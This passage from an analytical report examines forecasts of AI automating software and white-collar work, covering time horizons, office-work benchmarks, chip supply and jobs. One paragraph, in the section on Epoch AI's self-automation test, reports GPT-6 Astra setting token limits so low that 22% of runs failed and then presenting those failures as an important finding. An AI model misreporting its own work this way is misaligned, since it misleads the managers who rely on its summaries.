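Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. More revenue can pay for more compute, so higher investment than forecasters expected may explain some of the unexpectedly fast progress. If so, their past errors are weak evidence that AI will beat forecasts again once investment slows.

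Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's November results reportedly point to about a working week, which is at the upper end of her January range and well short of 100 hours, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

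### What AI achieves in engineers' daily work

Data from inside AI companies show much shorter task lengths than METR's trend does. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and got about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI estimate upward to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and by faulty tools.

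Estimates that convert Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR time horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. For OpenAI, the estimate is nearly nine hours on benchmark tasks, compared with 16 minutes at work. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves the benchmark estimate 3.3 times as long for OpenAI and 4.1 times as long for Google. The full gap still matters to an employer, because its engineers already know the code.

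A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would lag benchmarks by about 18 months if AI improved equally fast on both. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's 80% task length rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

OpenAI's published success rates partly support him. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in these groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and success falls with task length along the type of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, but this estimate is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

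If the pattern is real, AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable on short ones. An engineer with 30 tasks of 16 minutes each in a working day could hand them all to AI, but about six would come back wrong, and someone would have to identify them. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in success rates may not be entirely due to better models.

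The psychologist Gary Marcus's main objection to forecasts based on METR's chart is also about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50% success a low bar and points out that nobody has published horizons for 95% or 99%. Under METR's formula, Claude Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% imply horizons of roughly 50 minutes at 95% and ten minutes at 99%.

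Performance also varies widely with the type of work, and some core engineering is among the weakest.

| Type of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure, which cover August to October. A 75% failure rate on code for running models is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will soon beat the best engineers at every task. But an average engineer without experience of such systems might also fail many of these tasks, and OpenAI gives no human success rate.

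Researchers interviewed by OpenAI said that agents lack research taste (a sense of which ideas are worth trying) and produce poor work that people must check closely before using it at scale. All the central ideas that pre-training researchers named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the same group said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with a change that made his own idea work.

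Faster coding has not clearly led to an equal increase in useful results. OpenAI's researchers can now build some experimental tools in a day instead of several. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security notes that the company's supply of compute had also increased, so the rise could come from better agents, more chips or both. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running.

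### Can AI divide a long project into short tasks?

AI might not need a one-year time horizon to do a year's work. Cotra argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that people can rarely split a one-hour task, such as fixing one failed test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and teams nearly always split projects that would take one person years. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one group of agents might plan a large project and assign its parts to others.

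AI has already completed some very large projects of this kind. Cotra's examples are a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer) and a new version of a large computer game. She estimates that each would take one person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than one would expect from the models' measured horizons.

These projects were unusually well specified. Someone writing a compiler can test it on existing programs, and someone moving a game to a new system can compare the new version with the original. Engineers often lack such a reference. As Lee points out, goals at work can change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

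Cotra doubts that dividing projects will fully solve the problem. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could document and record their work in far more detail than a human team would. Horizons of a few weeks may therefore be enough for well-specified software. When Marcus says that an engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, he is describing a different job, because overseeing a project includes deciding what it should achieve.

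### How a spending slowdown would change the date

The table below illustrates how the date depends on the pace of progress and is not a forecast. The main threshold is 80% success on tasks that take a person a working year, a rough stand-in for an engineer who can usually finish a major project alone. Reaching it would not show that AI beats the best engineer at everything. For comparison, the table also includes a nearer threshold of a working month. The last column uses a more distant threshold, which assumes that real work stays 33 times as hard as METR's tasks, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI.

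Each calculation starts from Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour time horizon at 80% success in May 2026 and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months. Halving compute growth is assumed to immediately halve the pace of horizon growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

| Case | Working month | Working year | Working year, real company work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | December 2027 | January 2029 | July 2030 |
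| Compute growth halves from 2028 | December 2027 | February 2030 | February 2033 |
| AI research doubles the pace from 2027 | June 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 |

At half the pace, any progress still needed at the start of 2028 takes twice as long, so each remaining threshold is delayed by the time it would still have needed on the old trend. AI would already have reached the working-month threshold, so that one is not delayed. The working-year threshold would have been 13 months away, so it comes 13 months late, and the most distant threshold comes 31 months late. If research spending stopped growing altogether, the pace would fall to about a fifth and the delays would be four times as long, which is more than four years for the working-year threshold.

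Faster AI research makes a later slowdown matter less. If the pace doubled from 2027, AI would be within weeks of the working-year threshold when compute growth halved, and the slowdown would delay reaching it by less than a month. But the 3.6-month doubling time probably already includes some help from AI, so the pace would have to double on top of that. There would also have to be enough compute for both the AI researchers and their experiments.

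The choice of threshold affects the forecast date as much as the slowdown does. If the trend continues, AI reaches the threshold of a working year of real company work 31 months after the threshold of a working month. The first column is the relevant one if agents can divide projects into month-long pieces. If Naam is right that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, even the dates in the last column are too early.

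## Would all other white-collar work follow?

Other white-collar work will probably follow software, but later and at speeds that vary widely by field. In late 2026 the best AI models still fail most realistic office assignments, though their scores keep rising. A spending slowdown would slow this in two ways, because developers need compute to make a model good enough for a job and more compute to run enough copies of it.

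### What the forecasts claim

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made one of the boldest dated forecasts. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a period that ends in May 2030.

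Other forecasts are about skill. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun, who works on AI evaluation at UC Berkeley, says he sees "predictions everywhere" that AI agents will surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Sun and his colleagues built a test of professional work to check these predictions.

Automating most tasks, cutting jobs and outperforming workers are different outcomes, and one can happen without the others. If AI took over 15 of a lawyer's 20 regular tasks, but those 15 took up only a third of the week, Suleyman would be right about most tasks and the lawyer would still have two-thirds of a week's work. Employers could also cut half of their entry-level jobs while AI remained worse than their experienced staff, which would fulfil Amodei's forecast without AI outperforming white-collar workers in general.

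### Why software might be a guide

The main reason to expect other work to follow is that developers train the same models for programmers, accountants and other white-collar workers, so a better model can improve performance in many fields at once. A model that codes well can also write small programs to reconcile accounts or search thousands of contracts.

Amodei treats engineers as a preview of other occupations, since they were early to hand over much of their work to AI. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is far more sceptical of sudden change, agrees about which workers are affected first. He told AI researchers in a keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that they face the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists do.

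Developers are also now training models for office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes training GPT-6.2 Astra to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. On one test of legal assignments, OpenAI reports more than double the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about a sixth of the cost. Both pass rates could still be low, since 9% is more than double 4%, but the result suggests that progress outside software can be quick once a developer works on it.

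### Why other fields might lag

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is easier for an invoice's arithmetic than for whether a memo would persuade a board. Software has far more automatic tests than most office work. The Lowdown Blog (2026) quotes the computer scientist Graham Neubig as saying, "Code is right or wrong, but visual design is very subjective." This overstates the difference, because engineers also argue about design.

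Developers can pay experts to grade the rest, but this is slower and less reliable. On a sample of tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Suppose each expert chooses between two answers, one of which is better, and the experts err independently. Then 71% agreement means each picks the better answer about 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 92% of the time, at three times the cost. Progress in such fields may therefore depend on spending on graders as well as chips.

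Context is another obstacle. An accountant knows which client always files late and which manager has to approve an exception, and much of this is not written down. Even when it is, an AI system has to find it among emails, spreadsheets and old documents.

In July 2025, METR compared progress across fields by estimating time horizons on nine benchmarks. Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. In tests where a model operates a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

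A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the weaker skill would take 19 to 24 months to reach the stronger one's current level. If a slowdown in compute growth halved the pace, this lag between fields would double to 38 to 48 months. The size of the gap has probably changed since mid-2025, and METR had only rough estimates of how long humans take on some of the benchmarks. But an office job usually needs several skills, so the slowest to improve may determine when AI can do the whole job.

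### How well AI does office work

Scores on office work range from 2.5% to 83%, mainly because the tests set different tasks and different standards.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests how well models produce finished work such as a report or a spreadsheet, which experts compare with a professional's version. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals in 83% of comparisons in March 2026. Each prompt supplies all the necessary details, so the test doesn't measure how well models find context themselves. A second version, GDPval v2, uses longer workflows from real projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens. The gain shows that models are still improving on this kind of work, but not how close they are to professionals.

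The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on real freelance projects in areas such as product design, game development and data analysis. Judges assessed whether a reasonable client would accept each result (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. In one project, the best AI system produced a playable video game but ignored the instruction to give it a brewing theme. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later completed 1.3% of the projects, up from 0.8% for its predecessor. All of these models predate 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

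Sun's group at Berkeley gave no partial credit, so one missing file meant failure. PYMNTS reports that on the hardest assignments, which are long and require many correct steps, the systems passed 2.6% of the time on average. OpenAI's Codex did best there too, at 8.6%.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, made an even harder test called GDPx. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. In one finance task, the model works on a mock deal in which a private equity fund pays $880 million for about 62% of a snack company, and it has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. In the first results, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In a later round, GPT-6.2 Astra led overall but was weak at software engineering, so a model can improve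 at professional work in general without leading in software.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | At least as good as a professional's work | 83% | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
| Berkeley's test | Correct and complete | 26.2% | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
| GDPx | Passes a long assignment | 12% | Best model in early November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% | Manus, October 2025 |

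Low scores on the harder tests partly reflect how their makers chose the tasks. SemiAnalysis picked fields where the most advanced models should be worth the most, and left out government and real estate. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concluded that even very good results would not show that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

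### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, whose context and standards it knows. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against the same list of requirements they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

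The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is not 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and an editor would have rejected or revised every piece of their work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

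A mistake in a research task was more serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the summary could easily have believed this finding, so checking such work requires someone who could have done the work themselves.

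On 17 November, Epoch AI published results for six newer models, none of which met its employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even the top scorers could not do one research organisation's routine work to that standard. Eleven tasks from a single employer can't represent all offices, but Epoch AI's work is mostly writing, analysis and design at a computer, which should suit AI better than many jobs do.

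These results could change quickly, because small errors can make a task with many requirements fail completely. If a report has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the chance for each requirement rises to 98%, that figure rises to 67%. A modest improvement on each requirement can therefore make AI useful for a task within one or two model generations.

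The Decoder reported a similar pattern in another test of knowledge work. Claude Fable 5 led but fully solved only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. These errors may be harder to remove than the weaker models' errors, so the probability of meeting each requirement may not keep rising as quickly.

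Epoch AI now partly automates the making of basic charts. It removed that task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Tests that drop tasks once AI can do them will understate how much office work AI has taken on. Anson Ho failed to automate any of his own tasks at Epoch AI in a first attempt in February, but he expected AI to succeed by the end of the decade.

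### Are there enough chips to run the copies?

A model that could do an accountant's job would still need chips for every hour it worked. Epoch AI has estimated how many agents the world could run on the fast memory that manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027, since this memory limits the production of AI chips. An agent here means one continuously running session of a leading model. The estimate converts expected memory shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*).

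Epoch AI puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running at once. A week has 168 hours, so an agent that never stops supplies 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours:

working weeks supplied per week = agents × 168 / 40

That makes 139 to 718 million full-time weeks. For comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 87 million professional and clerical workers in 2024, with about 70 million in management, professional and related occupations and 17 million in office and administrative support. The count includes nurses and teachers, who do only part of their work at a computer. Li and Bye use Deloitte's somewhat higher estimate of 100 million knowledge workers.

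The table below varies the assumptions. Li and Bye treat 20% as a conservative estimate of the share of compute for paying customers. The third row adds the assumption that half of the agents' work is unusable.

| Use of the chips | Agents at once | Full-time weeks supplied | Per US professional or clerical worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All run leading models | 33 to 171 million | 139 to 718 million | 1.6 to 8.3 |
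| 20% run leading models | 7 to 34 million | 28 to 144 million | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 20%, and half the work fails | 7 to 34 million | 14 to 72 million | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| All run DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 92 |

The first row is an upper limit, because developers also need chips for training and experiments, and data centres may not be ready when the chips arrive. The table also counts an hour of AI work as equal to an hour of human work. Agents often work much faster than people, which would raise the figures, but a job might need several agents at once, which would lower them. Under the more cautious assumptions in the third row, there would not be enough chips to replace all US professional and clerical workers by the end of 2027, let alone those elsewhere, even if the models were good enough.

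The number of copies is probably the smaller problem because, as the last row shows, cheap models could already supply far more hours than all the world's office workers, but they can't do the jobs. Epoch AI made the same point about an earlier estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million digital workers. It warned that this did not mean 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, because many tasks are beyond current AI no matter how much inference compute it uses.

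However, new abilities need a lot of compute at first. If the first model that can do an accountant's whole job needed 20 times as much compute per hour as today's best agents, the 20% share would supply only 1.4 to 7.2 million working weeks, enough to do the work of at most 8% of US professional and clerical workers. If the compute needed then fell fivefold a year, in line with the slower of Epoch AI's estimates for falling prices, the 20-fold difference would disappear in 22 months without any additional chips.

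A halt in spending growth would lengthen this wait, but by much less than it would delay the ability itself. If the stock of chips triples and efficiency improves fivefold every year, the number of copies grows tenfold in about 10 months. If spending is flat and the stock grows only 1.5-fold a year, the same increase takes 14 months, or 18 months if efficiency gains also slow to threefold a year. By contrast, in Whitfill and colleagues' model, flat research spending from 2028 would delay the working-year threshold for software by more than four years.

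Customers also have to pay for the agents. Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies used 20% of the compute to serve customers at current prices, they would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, equal to 8% to 16% of US output. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices may therefore have to fall, or many chips may sit idle. If weak demand led investors to stop funding new chips, models would take longer to become able to do the harder office jobs, the ones that would bring in enough revenue to justify the investment.

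### Better than workers, or instead of them?

Narayanan argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks capability is only one of the factors that determine whether an employer can rely on AI, and that jobs will change radically as people take on work that complements it. He makes an exception for a future break in the trend, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. His argument is about how soon employers would replace people, so it could hold even if AI outperformed people on most tests.

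An employer may keep an accountant even if AI outperforms them, because clients want to deal with a person or the law requires someone to take responsibility. It may also cut jobs long before AI outperforms anyone. Suppose AI takes over 30% of the hours worked in a department of 100 people, and checking its work takes 10% of the original hours. The same work then needs 80 people. The employer could cut 20 jobs, or keep all 100 if demand for the department's work rose by a quarter.

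Adoption is growing quickly but is far from universal. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August on a seven-day average, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from rereading stored text, so the comparison greatly overstates how much new work the agents did.

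None of these figures measures employment, and the AI companies themselves are still hiring. Anthropic's staff more than doubled in a year, although its agents far outnumber its employees. Epoch AI estimated in May that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. This high revenue per employee could reflect gains from using AI, but both companies also spend heavily on compute, which produces much of what they sell. Hiring at fast-growing companies is a poor guide to hiring at employers with steady demand, which could reduce their staff by taking on fewer beginners. Entry-level employment could therefore fall years before AI outperforms experienced professionals.
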